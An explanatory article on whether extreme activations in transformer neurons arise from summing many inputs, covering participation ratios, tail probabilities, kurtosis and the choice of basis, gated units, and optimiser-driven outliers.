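# Do high activations in transformer neurons come mainly from summing many inputs, and what can be read from them?

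## What is a high activation, and what would it mean for aggregation to produce it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. A tokenizer cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Most are small, but a few are several thousand times the typical value.

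Interpretability research tries to work out from these internal numbers what a network computes. One common way to find a neuron's meaning is to collect the passages that give it its highest values and look for what they have in common. This works only if a high value has an identifiable cause in the text, and researchers usually look for that cause in the token where the value occurs. But a neuron computes its value from hundreds or thousands of inputs, and many moderate inputs may add up to a high value without any single input being large. If most high activations arise that way, a high value is poor evidence about the token where it occurs.

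### One token through one block

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every attention block and every feed-forward block adds its output. The vector's coordinates are called channels. GPT-2 small has 768 channels, and LLaMA-3.2-1B has 2,048.

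Before each block the network rescales a copy of the stream. Llama models do this with RMSNorm, which divides every channel by the root mean square of all channels:

h_k = g_k · x_k / √(average of x_j² over all channels j)

Here x_k is the value in channel k, and g_k is a learned scale. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset.

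Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads, and for token i each head computes

Σ_j a_ij · (h_j W), summed over token i and all tokens before it.

W is the head's own matrix. The head computes the weights a_ij by comparing token i with each token j. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average, which in any one channel cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. The block sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to the stream.

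The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the normalised channels, the pre-activation, and passes it through a nonlinear function φ:

z_u = Σ_k w_uk · h_k + b_u, and then n_u = φ(z_u)

Many recent models leave out the constant b_u and use gated units instead. A gated unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same channels, after passing one of them through a nonlinearity:

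n_u = SiLU(Σ_k w_uk · h_k) · (Σ_k w′_uk · h_k)

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. Each neuron's activation n_u scales a fixed output vector v_u, and the block adds the sum Σ_u n_u · v_u to the residual stream. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons in each block.

Since every block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all blocks so far. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this out as

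H_(i+1) = H_1 + Σ_j F_j(RMSNorm(H_j)), for j from 1 to i,

where F_j stands for block j. Addition thus happens over channels inside a neuron, over tokens inside an attention head, over neurons at the output of a feed-forward block, and over blocks in the stream. "Aggregation" can refer to any of these.

Some papers also call a coordinate of the residual stream a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for values that follow the nonlinearity, which makes sense because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons special coordinates, and each is more likely to have a meaning of its own. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the network's output.

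### Three kinds of high

A neuron's activation can be high relative to the neuron's own range, meaning that its value on a token is near the top of what the neuron reaches over a large body of text, whatever the absolute size. This is the sense that matters when researchers infer what a neuron represents from the examples that activate it most. It implies little about influence, because a neuron with a high activation may barely change the output of its block if its output weights are small. For this reason, *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with hallucination, scores each neuron by the output it produces rather than by its raw value.

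A massive activation is a single value in the residual stream, at one token and one channel, that is far larger than nearly all the values around it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, require a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B they measured top values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values qualified, all in two fixed channels and at either the first token or the first full stop or line break. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) uses the ratio of the largest value to the median, which makes massiveness a matter of degree.

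An outlier dimension is a channel with high activations across many tokens. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) fed 50,000 text fragments to eight models and ranked all last-layer activations by absolute value. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1 percent, so it had to be extreme on at least half of the inputs. They found 36 such channels among the 5,120 in pythia-12b, but only 4 in opt-13b.

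Massive activations and outlier dimensions hardly overlap. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied an older criterion for outlier channels, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of tokens, on over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Macocco and colleagues looked for massive activations in the last layer, where their outlier dimensions are, and found none.

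The three also differ in what they aggregate. A neuron's value depends on a sum over channels, computed separately for each token. A massive activation is a running total over blocks, though Sun, Chen and colleagues report that in the two LLaMA2 models it appears within a single layer rather than building up gradually. An outlier dimension is defined by a median over thousands of texts, so a chance combination of inputs in one text cannot account for it. Evidence about the origin of massive activations therefore doesn't explain why an ordinary neuron fires strongly, unless someone shows that the same mechanism produces both.

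### A trivial claim and a substantial one

The claim that high activations come from summing many inputs has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, it means only that every high activation is computed from a sum over many inputs. This is trivially true. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, for example, every pre-activation is a sum of 2,048 products, whether the total is 0.01 or 10. Since this holds for low values too, it cannot explain why some values are high.

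The strong form of the aggregation claim is that extreme activations are diffuse sums, in which many moderate terms have the same sign and no single input or token explains the result. This would be false if one or a few terms supplied nearly all of the sum. It would also be false if the size came from multiplication. For example, if both factors of a gated unit equal 10, the unit's value is 100, although the sum behind each factor is no more than 10.

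The strong form also conflates "no single input" with "no single token", but the first can be true when the second is false. The vector of a single word typically has non-zero values in most channels, so a neuron that responds only to that word may collect its pre-activation in small amounts from all 2,048 channels. The sum is then spread across channels even though one token explains it completely.

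### Counting the contributors

To test the strong form one needs a number for how diffuse a sum is. Call the terms of the sum c_1, c_2 and so on, and give each term its share of the total of squares:

p_i = c_i² / Σ_j c_j²

The effective number of contributors is then

N = 1 / Σ_i p_i²

With 1,000 equal terms, every p_i is 0.001, the squares of the p_i sum to 0.001, and N is 1,000. With one term of 100 and 999 terms of 0.01, the large term's p_i is 0.99999 and N is barely above 1.

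The formula has long been known as the participation ratio, and physicists and neuroscientists use versions of it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses it to count how many directions a residual stream occupies and explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies it to feed-forward activations, with each neuron's squared activation summed over all tokens. That measures how evenly a layer uses its neurons, not how many inputs produced a high activation in any one of them.

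*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example near the concentrated end, and calls the shares p_i the energy distribution. When one input channel of a feed-forward block grows very large, the block's output approaches a fixed mixture of its neurons' output vectors. For channel 894 in an early block of LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 neurons has a share of 0.9998 in that mixture, so N is about 1.0004. This share is calculated from the weights, in the limit of an ever larger input, so it describes how the block responds to an extreme channel value, not to an average token.

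N has a weakness that matters for the strong form. Squaring favours large terms, so N can be close to 1 even when the small terms supply most of the sum. With one term of 100 and 999 terms of 1, for example, N is 1.2, although the small terms account for 91 percent of the total of 1,099. A low N shows that one term is much larger than each of the others. To tell whether it also outweighs all of them together, one has to check its share of the actual sum.

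Squaring also discards the sign, so N counts terms that cancel each other. Suppose 505 terms equal +1 and 495 equal −1. The sum is only 10, but N is 1,000. Now suppose one term equals +10, 495 equal +1 and 495 equal −1. The sum is again 10, equal to the one large term because the others cancel, but N is 108. The total of the absolute values divided by the size of the net sum measures this cancellation, so it is useful to report with N. The ratio is 100 in both examples, which is high enough to mean that N mostly describes terms with no net effect.

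Cancellation on this scale does occur. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model of GPT-2 small's size and counted how many upstream components make up ninety percent of a neuron's incoming drive. The count was about a dozen when contributions kept their signs and many thousands when they were measured by absolute value. For the predicted token's score at the model's output, the median counts were 53 with signs and 23,971 by absolute value, out of 46,080 components.

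The dozen may not be the true number, because heavy cancellation alone makes a signed count small. The count starts from the most positive contribution and stops when the running total reaches ninety percent of the net. Among the 505 positive and 495 negative terms above, any nine of the positive ones reach that threshold, although nothing sets them apart from the other 496. Deleting components is a better check. When Oskin removed the sources in the signed count, a neuron's activation fell by two thirds; removing the same number of random upstream components left it unchanged. So in this model a few inputs do matter far more than the rest. However, this is one small model in a single-author preprint, and Oskin picked the neurons for their part in a prediction, not for extreme values.

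### What counts as one contributor

The effective number N depends on how we divide the sum into terms, and the same sum can be divided in more than one way. Suppose a feature (some recognisable property of the input) corresponds to a direction spread evenly across 1,000 channels, and a neuron's input weights point along that direction. If the feature is present with strength s, each channel contributes s/1000 to the pre-activation, and N is 1,000. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis lies along the feature, the pre-activation is still s, but it consists of one term, and N is 1.

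There is usually no reason to prefer the original channels over other directions. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that nothing in the residual stream forces features to line up with individual channels. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, the directions for the same concepts in two models that differed only in their random seed were about 90 degrees apart, as random directions would be. A high count by channel is therefore expected by default and is weak support for the strong form. The few channels with massive activations are an exception, because they plainly matter individually. Even a low count by channel doesn't fully settle whether the activation came from summing many inputs, since each channel's value is itself a sum over all earlier blocks.

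*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) states that if a vector x is the sum of parts v_i, then Wx + b equals the sum of the W·v_i plus b. The contributions therefore add up correctly however x is divided.

One natural way to divide the sum is by earlier component. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) takes the output of each preceding attention head and feed-forward block, applies LayerNorm, and computes the dot product with a neuron's input weights. It uses this to test whether induction heads (attention heads that help continue a repeated sequence) drive six "entropy neurons", which affect how confident the model's predictions are. The heads contributed strongly and directly to only one of the six. For the other five, their direct contribution was often negative even though the neuron's activation rose. *Interpreting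 Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) scores heads with a similar dot product and calls a head active when its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of heads pass that threshold for any neuron, so finding active heads does not show that the sum is concentrated in them.

Another division is by source token, which bears most directly on what a high value can reveal about the text. *DePass* (2025) splits every token's hidden state into additive parts, one for each input token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traces a source token's contribution through a single attention head, as the attention weight times the head's transformation of that token's vector. It can then divide the source vector into learned features using transcoders, which are trained substitutes for feed-forward blocks with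 units that researchers find easier to interpret. Such splits usually hold some quantities fixed. For instance, Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm is linear only if its divisor is treated as a constant. The divisor actually depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up to the right total but don't explain the divisor's value.

The count also depends on the size of the units. When Oskin counted whole attention heads instead of the 64 channels inside each head, the 53 components behind a prediction became 24. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) defines contributions that add up exactly to the same total at every level, from whole subnetworks down to single input-to-output paths, so a coarse count and a fine count can both be correct. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits,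 the paper examines a neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but added little to the score for "3". The neuron has 16,384 paths to that score. Large positive and large negative contributions along these paths cancelled, and grouping the paths by the next neuron hid most of this cancellation. The example concerns a neuron's effects rather than its inputs, and an image classifier rather than a language model, but the arithmetic of grouping is the same.

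Counting by learned feature comes closest to addressing what an activation means, and superposition makes it necessary. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons or channels by assigning features to overlapping combinations of them. As a result, some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found many such neurons in the early layers, where a compound like "social security" corresponds to a combination of several of them. When a polysemantic neuron is high, one of its features may be strongly present, or several may be weakly present at once. Unlike a count by channel, a count by feature can distinguish these cases if the learned dictionary has found the right features, but any error in the dictionary carries over into the count.

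## Can adding up many inputs produce an extreme value by itself?

Counting contributors helps explain a high activation after it occurs, and probability theory can predict how often a sum of many moderate terms should reach an extreme value. Extreme sums almost never occur when the terms are independent, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but a slight correlation between the terms is enough to make extreme sums common.

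### Independent inputs mostly cancel

Suppose a neuron adds n contributions, each of which varies from token to token around zero with standard deviation σ. If the contributions are independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. For 1,000 contributions with a standard deviation of 0.03, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.95. If every contribution were +0.03 on the same token, the sum would be 30, but independent contributions practically never all have the same sign at once.

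The central limit theorem also gives the shape of the distribution. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, writes the sum of n independent draws of a variable X as

n · E[X] + √n · Z + smaller terms

Here E[X] is the average of X, and Z is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and the same variance as X, which must be finite. In the example E[X] is zero, so only the Gaussian part remains. A sum of 10 is 10.5 standard deviations from zero. The probability of exceeding it is about 3 in 10²⁶, so a machine computing a trillion such sums per second would produce a larger one about once every million years.

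The central limit theorem is more reliable in the middle of a distribution than far out in the tail, so this number needs a check. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, derive the Chernoff bound, which holds for every n and every s ≥ 0:

P(sum ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) · (E[e^(sX)])ⁿ

If each contribution is +0.03 or −0.03 with equal probability, a suitable s makes the right-hand side at most exp(−t²/(2nσ²)). For t = 10, this bound is exp(−55.6), or about 7 in 10²⁵. The sum therefore has almost no chance of reaching 10, even if the Gaussian approximation is inaccurate there.

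This reasoning suits a network with random weights better than a trained one. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* applies the central limit theorem to a neuron's weighted sum but notes that the theorem fails for some weight vectors. The simplest exception is a vector with a single non-zero entry, for which the sum has the distribution of that one input. In a large network, these exceptions are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible weight vectors, but so are the vectors that perform a given task, and it's hard to prove that the two sets don't overlap.

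Independence is also a stronger condition than zero correlation. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a minimal example, a network with one Gaussian input X whose output adds two terms that are uncorrelated but both depend on X. If each weight is randomly +1 or −1 and there is no nonlinearity, each term is either X or −X. The terms cancel half the time and otherwise add up to 2X or −2X, so the sum isn't Gaussian.

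### Alignment matters more than the number of inputs

If every pair of contributions has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum becomes

nσ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the same 1,000 contributions have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their sum has a variance of 90.8 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. A sum of 10 is then about one standard deviation from zero. If the sum is roughly Gaussian, it exceeds 10 on about 15 percent of tokens, even though the number and size of the contributions haven't changed.

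One way to get such correlations is through a shared cause. Let each contribution be

c_k = 0.03 · (√0.1 · F + √0.9 · e_k)

where F is the same for all channels, each e_k is private to one channel, and all of them are independent with standard deviation 1. In the sum, the shared part grows in proportion to n and the private parts only in proportion to √n. The shared part has a standard deviation of 9.5, the private parts together 0.9. When the sum is 10, nearly all of it comes from F.

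A researcher who looked only at the channels would miss this. When the sum is 10, the average contribution is 0.01, a third of the standard deviation of a single contribution, so no channel stands out. If F and the private parts are Gaussian, the effective number of contributors N from the previous section is about 340. The sum is spread across many channels, but a single factor explains it, as with the neuron in the previous section that responds to only one word.

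A pre-activation without a constant term is a dot product, so it equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector times the cosine of the angle between them. If the learned scales in RMSNorm are all 1, the normalised input always has length √n. With 1,000 channels and weights of size 0.03, the input has length 31.6 and the weight vector has length 0.95, so the pre-activation can't exceed 30. For an input in a random direction, the cosine is typically about 0.03 and the pre-activation about 0.95. For the pre-activation to reach 10, the cosine has to be one third.

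If the contributions were independent and the weights stayed the same size, it would take about 111,000 channels for a sum of 10 to be one standard deviation from zero. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 2,048. Alignment between the input and the weights therefore matters much more than the number of inputs.

Training tends to create this alignment. The gradient of a pre-activation with respect to the neuron's weights is the input vector, so plain gradient descent changes the weights by adding and subtracting multiples of the inputs. After many steps, the weights reflect the inputs that mattered for the loss, and the terms of the sum are no longer independent.

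The activations of trained transformers also vary much more in some directions than in others. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, by Liu, Paquette and Sous, reports that the spectrum of hidden activations decays as a power law with an exponent below 1, and that the exponent gradually increases across layers. As an illustration, if the variance along the i-th direction falls as i^(−0.8) over 1,000 directions, the leading direction has about 6.5 percent of the total variance, compared with 0.1 percent if all were equal. A neuron whose weights point along that direction would have a standard deviation of 7.6, about eight times the 0.95 of the independent case, and a value of 10 would again be ordinary. The paper's abstract does not describe how individual neurons align with these directions.

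### Two routes to a rare sum

Large sums are common when the terms are correlated and rare when they are independent. Large-deviation theory, the part of probability theory that studies such rare events, describes what the terms look like when the sum is extreme. The result depends on the terms' tails. A variable X is light-tailed if E[e^(sX)] is finite for some s > 0, which means its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. If the expectation is infinite for every s > 0, X is heavy-tailed.

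Cramér's theorem covers light tails. As Nair and colleagues state it, the terms have to be independent, identically distributed and light-tailed. For any a above their average, the probability that the sum S_n exceeds an then satisfies

−log P(S_n > an) / n → the maximum over s > 0 of (as − log E[e^(sX)])

For Gaussian terms with mean zero, the right-hand side is a²/(2σ²). If 1,000 terms sum to 10, then a = 0.01. With σ = 0.03, the total exponent is 55.6, the same as in the Chernoff bound above.

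The proof also shows how the rare event happens. Given that the sum is extreme, each term behaves as if it came from a slightly different distribution, obtained by multiplying the original density by e^(sx) and rescaling it, with s chosen so that the new mean is a. For Gaussian terms, this only shifts the mean from 0 to 0.01, so each term contributes slightly more on average and none is exceptional. This is the diffuse sum of the strong form, which Nair and colleagues call a conspiracy. Independent inputs can produce a high value this way, but it is extremely improbable.

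For most heavy-tailed distributions, a single term is usually responsible. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, study the class of subexponential distributions, which includes nearly all heavy-tailed ones that come up in practice. For non-negative independent terms from such a distribution and any fixed n,

P(X_1 + … + X_n > t) / (n · P(X_1 > t)) → 1 as t → ∞

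For large t, n · P(X_1 > t) is also approximately the probability that the largest term alone exceeds t. So when the sum is extreme, it is almost always because one term is extreme. Mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump. The principle needs stronger conditions if n grows with t. Nair and colleagues prove it in that case for tails that fall roughly as a power x^(−α) with α > 1.

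When a sum of independent heavy-tailed terms is extreme, the largest term accounts for almost all of the excess. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove that the other n − 1 terms of such a sum behave in the limit like ordinary independent draws.

The probability of an extreme sum in the example depends strongly on the tails of the contributions' distribution. If the 1,000 contributions keep their standard deviation of 0.03 but follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the probability that the sum exceeds 10 is about 6 in a million, compared with 3 in 10²⁶ for the Gaussian approximation. This t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tail probability falls only as the inverse cube of the distance from the center. When the sum does exceed 10, one contribution is typically more than 300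 times the standard deviation.

Even when the terms are heavy-tailed, many of them together can produce a moderately large sum. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2024) distinguishes a Gaussian scenario, in which all terms contribute to the deviation, from one in which a single term is atypically large. In the Student's t example, the two scenarios are about equally likely when the sum is near 3.5. Below that, a large sum usually comes from many terms, and above it from one. A researcher who examined only moderately high values of this sum could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the most extreme ones.

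Nair and colleagues consider two independent variables that have mean 1 but happen to add up to 10. If the variables follow a light-tailed Weibull distribution with shape parameter 2, each probably contributes about 5. With shape parameter 0.5, the distribution is heavy-tailed and one variable probably contributes nearly everything. Exponential variables are the borderline case, where all splits are equally likely. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that single-big-jump behaviour can also occur outside the heavy-tailed class.

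These theorems apply to a transformer only as a guide, because its inputs are neither independent nor identically distributed. RMSNorm also puts an upper limit on every pre-activation, so none is heavy-tailed by the formal definition. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2018) extends the principle to correlated terms and to distributions with a finite cutoff, but tests it on physical models such as laser cooling, not on neural networks.

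### What the measured distributions look like

Histograms of transformer activations look roughly like bell curves, but they are not Gaussian. Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture describe GPT-2's activations as lying between a Gaussian and a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with exponential tails. They later reported in *Basic facts about language models during training* that values in the residual stream of the Pythia models start out close to Gaussian and become logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 training steps. This happened at every size they examined, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

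Gaussian and logistic distributions differ little in the middle but hugely in the tail. A Gaussian variable exceeds 10 standard deviations less than once in 10²³ draws, whereas a logistic one does so about once in 75 million. The logistic distribution is still light-tailed, though its exponential tail puts it at the borderline, so a logistic fit is not evidence that a single large input produced the extreme value.

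The persistence of heavier-than-Gaussian tails counts against the simplest version of the aggregation claim. If the channels were independent and the weights similar in size, each round of summing would remove these tails, because the sum of 1,000 independent logistic terms of equal size is almost exactly Gaussian. Their persistence suggests that the terms are dependent or very unequal, or that something other than summing restores the tails, such as the multiplication in gated units. The tails may also come from pooling, since a histogram that combines many channels with different spreads has heavier tails than any single channel.

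The largest values don't fit the logistic curve either. *Basic facts about language models during training* reports that the outliers in Pythia's residual stream are much more extreme than draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. LLaMA2-7B has a massive activation of 2,622. If the values in its hidden state followed a logistic distribution centered on zero with a median magnitude of 0.2, the probability of a value that large would be about 1 in 10⁶²⁵⁵. Such values need a separate explanation because they can't be extrapolated from ordinary activations.

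### Kurtosis and the choice of coordinates

The usual measure of how heavy the tails are is the kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (variance)²

Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so extreme values get most of the weight. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and 4.2 for a logistic one, though some papers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis. If the values in a vector average zero, their kurtosis is the number of channels divided by N, the effective number of channels that make up the vector's squared length. For example, a vector with 1,280 channels and a kurtosis of 3 has an N of about 427. If only one channel were nonzero, the average would not be zero, but the kurtosis would still be close to 1,280. N measures how a token's vector is spread over its channels, not how many terms produced one neuron's value.

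Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used kurtosis to investigate why outliers occur in particular channels. They argue that, because one can rotate the residual stream and undo the rotation in the adjoining matrices, nothing in the architecture (apart from a small effect of LayerNorm) should make individual channels special. Each feature should then point in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian. A sum of such features also has Gaussian coordinates, so the kurtosis across the channels of one token should be 3.

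Elhage and colleagues tested this on a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels, using 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels reached an absolute value above 6 at least once, and the kurtosis was far above 3. After they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The rotation preserves each vector's length and information but spreads a large value over all the channels. For example, a value of 60 in one of 1,280 channels typically becomes about 1.7 in each.

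Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two possible causes. LayerNorm depends on the choice of coordinates, so they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that does not. The model performed equally well, and the tails were as heavy as before or slightly heavier. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, they rotated the trained model, which raised its loss by less than the difference between random seeds.

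They also trained two models with rotations built in. In one, every block read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same random rotation. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models trained about as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. With the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the blocks computed. With independent rotations, only small tails remained there, mostly in early layers. Extreme values thus build up when many layers share the same coordinates, but a model of this size can train well without them.

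The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of the weight updates during training. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, using running averages of that weight's gradient, so it treats the existing coordinates differently from rotated ones. Elhage and colleagues concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had reached it by elimination.

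Later experiments changed the optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing the running averages. This greatly reduced the kurtosis and eliminated the channels with high values at all token positions. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found lower kurtosis with rotated versions of Adam and a related optimiser. *S2D* (2026) cites several such results, including a comparison in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with plain stochastic gradient descent. *S2D* concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation.

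This is strong evidence that the optimiser affects whether large values collect in a few channels. It is weaker evidence that the outliers in an existing model have no function, since a model trained with Adam may come to rely on values that a differently trained model doesn't need. *Basic facts about language models during training* leans towards the view that they do have a function, because they form in the early blocks and shrink again before the output. The rotation result matters more for the aggregation claim, because it shows that whether a token's vector contains an extreme value depends partly on the choice of coordinates. That choice is free in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where the nonlinearity fixes the coordinates.

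### The shape of a distribution does not identify the terms

Even a perfect description of how a neuron's values are distributed would not show how the high ones arise. The same distribution, however heavy its tail, could come from a network where 1,000 channels each supply a thousandth of the neuron's value on every token, or from one where a single channel supplies all of it.

A sum can also have a heavy tail without any dominant term. Suppose that on 99 percent of tokens a neuron adds 1,000 independent Gaussian contributions with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that on the remaining 1 percent all the contributions are ten times as large. Across all tokens the contributions are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because they all become large on the same tokens. The kurtosis of the sum is about 76, and values above 10 occur on about 0.15 percent of tokens, almost always when the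 contributions are large. Every one of these sums is diffuse, so the heavy tail is not a sign of a single big jump.

The values in the channels of a token's residual stream can look Gaussian even if they have a single cause. If the stream contained only one feature, pointing in a random direction, its channel values would still look like Gaussian draws, which is the first step in the argument by Elhage and colleagues. A Gaussian histogram therefore can't show whether a particular high activation is the sum of many small inputs. That requires examining the terms of the sum on the token where the activation occurred.

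## What do activation functions, gates and normalisation add to a sum?

A transformer applies activation functions, attention averages and normalisation between one weighted sum and the next. Most recent models also multiply pairs of sums in gated units. Activation functions and attention averages cannot enlarge a value, and normalisation can do so only up to a limit. A gated unit can roughly square its input, so it can turn two ordinary sums into an extreme value.

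### Operations that select or limit

The common ungated activation functions multiply the pre-activation z by a factor between 0 and 1:

ReLU(z) = z · (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The output is therefore never larger in size than the input. Large positive values pass almost unchanged, and negative ones become zero or nearly zero. The lowest possible output is about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

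This selection can make a distribution look more extreme even though no value grows. If z is standard normal, its kurtosis is 3, but the kurtosis of ReLU(z) is 5.4. ReLU sets half of the values to zero, which lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.58, so the high values are more standard deviations from the mean.

Attention's weighted average can't enlarge a value either. If 100 tokens all supply a value of 1, their sum is 100 but their average is 1. A head's output can therefore be large only if at least one token's transformed vector is already large. An attention block can still enlarge values, because a head's matrix can stretch a vector and the block adds up the outputs of its heads.

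Without its learned scales, RMSNorm gives every vector of n channels the length √n, so no single channel can exceed √n in magnitude. This limit is about 45 for the 2,048 channels of LLaMA-3.2-1B. A learned scale g_k changes the limit for channel k to |g_k|·√n. For example, if a vector with LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 channels has one massive activation of 2,622 and values of 0.2 everywhere else, its root mean square is about 41. RMSNorm without learned scales then reduces the massive activation to 64 and the other values to 0.005.

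If the root mean square is below 1, RMSNorm enlarges every channel by the same factor, so only the learned scales can make one channel stand out more from the others. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites earlier evidence that pre-normalisation layers, which normalise the input of each block, amplify outliers. This is compatible with the limit because pre-normalisation lets the residual stream grow.

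### How a gated unit squares its input

Consider a gated unit that depends on a single channel with normalised value x. Let g be the channel's weight in the gate and u its weight in the other sum, which many papers call the up-projection. The unit's value is

n = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x) = g·u·x² / (1 + e^(−g·x))

When g·x is large and positive, the exponential is close to zero and n is approximately g·u·x². With g = u = 1, inputs of 10 and 20 give about 100 and 400. When g·x is large and negative, the denominator is huge, so an input of −10 gives only about 0.005. If u is −1 instead, an input of 10 gives about −100, so a gated unit can also reach large negative values, unlike a ReLU neuron. With g = u = 1, the output is larger than x only if x exceeds about 1.28. Smaller positive inputs shrink, which widens the gap between moderate and high values.

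With many channels, the unit multiplies two different sums. In the earlier example of 1,000 channels and weights of size 0.03, RMSNorm limits each sum to 30. If the gate and up weights point in the same direction, both sums can reach 30 on the same input, and the product is 900. If they are perpendicular, the input that gives the largest product lies halfway between them, each sum reaches about 21, and the product is 450. Alignment only doubles the maximum, but it makes large products much more likely, because any input that makes one sum large also makes the other large.

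The following table compares the tails. The variables z, z₁ and z₂ are standard normal, and z₁ and z₂ are independent. The function max(0, ·) replaces SiLU, which it closely resembles for large inputs.

| Value | Kurtosis | Chance of exceeding the mean by 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| z | 3 | 8 in 10²⁴ |
| max(0, z) | 5.4 | 2 in 10¹⁰ |
| z₁ · z₂ | 9 | 5 in a million |
| z² | 15 | 1 in 10,000 |
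| max(0, z₁) · z₂ | 18 | 6 in 100,000 |
| max(0, z) · z | 25 | 3 in 10,000 |

The 9 is the product of the two fourth moments, 3 · 3. For z², the average of (z² − 1)⁴ is 60 and the variance is 2, which gives 60/2² = 15.

Every row starts from Gaussian sums, which may be completely diffuse. When max(0, z₁) · z₂ exceeds its mean by 10 standard deviations, both sums are typically near 2.7, which is unusual but not extreme. This contradicts the strong form of the aggregation claim, because it shows that a gated neuron can have heavy tails even if no input is large and neither sum is extreme.

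### Alignment of gate and up weights in training

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, encountered this squaring when they trained Llama2 7B in FP8, an 8-bit number format with a narrow range. The loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens of normal training, twice the length of earlier FP8 experiments. Keeping only the gated units' outputs in a 16-bit format prevented this, which suggests that the gated units caused the divergence, rather than attention or RMSNorm.

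In one neuron that produced outliers, the gate and up weights were almost uncorrelated early in training. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens, their correlation rose sharply and the weights grew. In another neuron, the two weight vectors became strongly anti-aligned, which produces large negative values.

Fishman and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that training includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights, that it has converged, and that the gate's pre-activation is so large in size on every input that the sigmoid inside SiLU is practically flat. The gate weights w and the up weights w′ then satisfy

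w′ = A·w and w = A·w′

where A is a symmetric matrix built from the training inputs. It follows that w = A²·w, from which they conclude that w′ equals w or −w.

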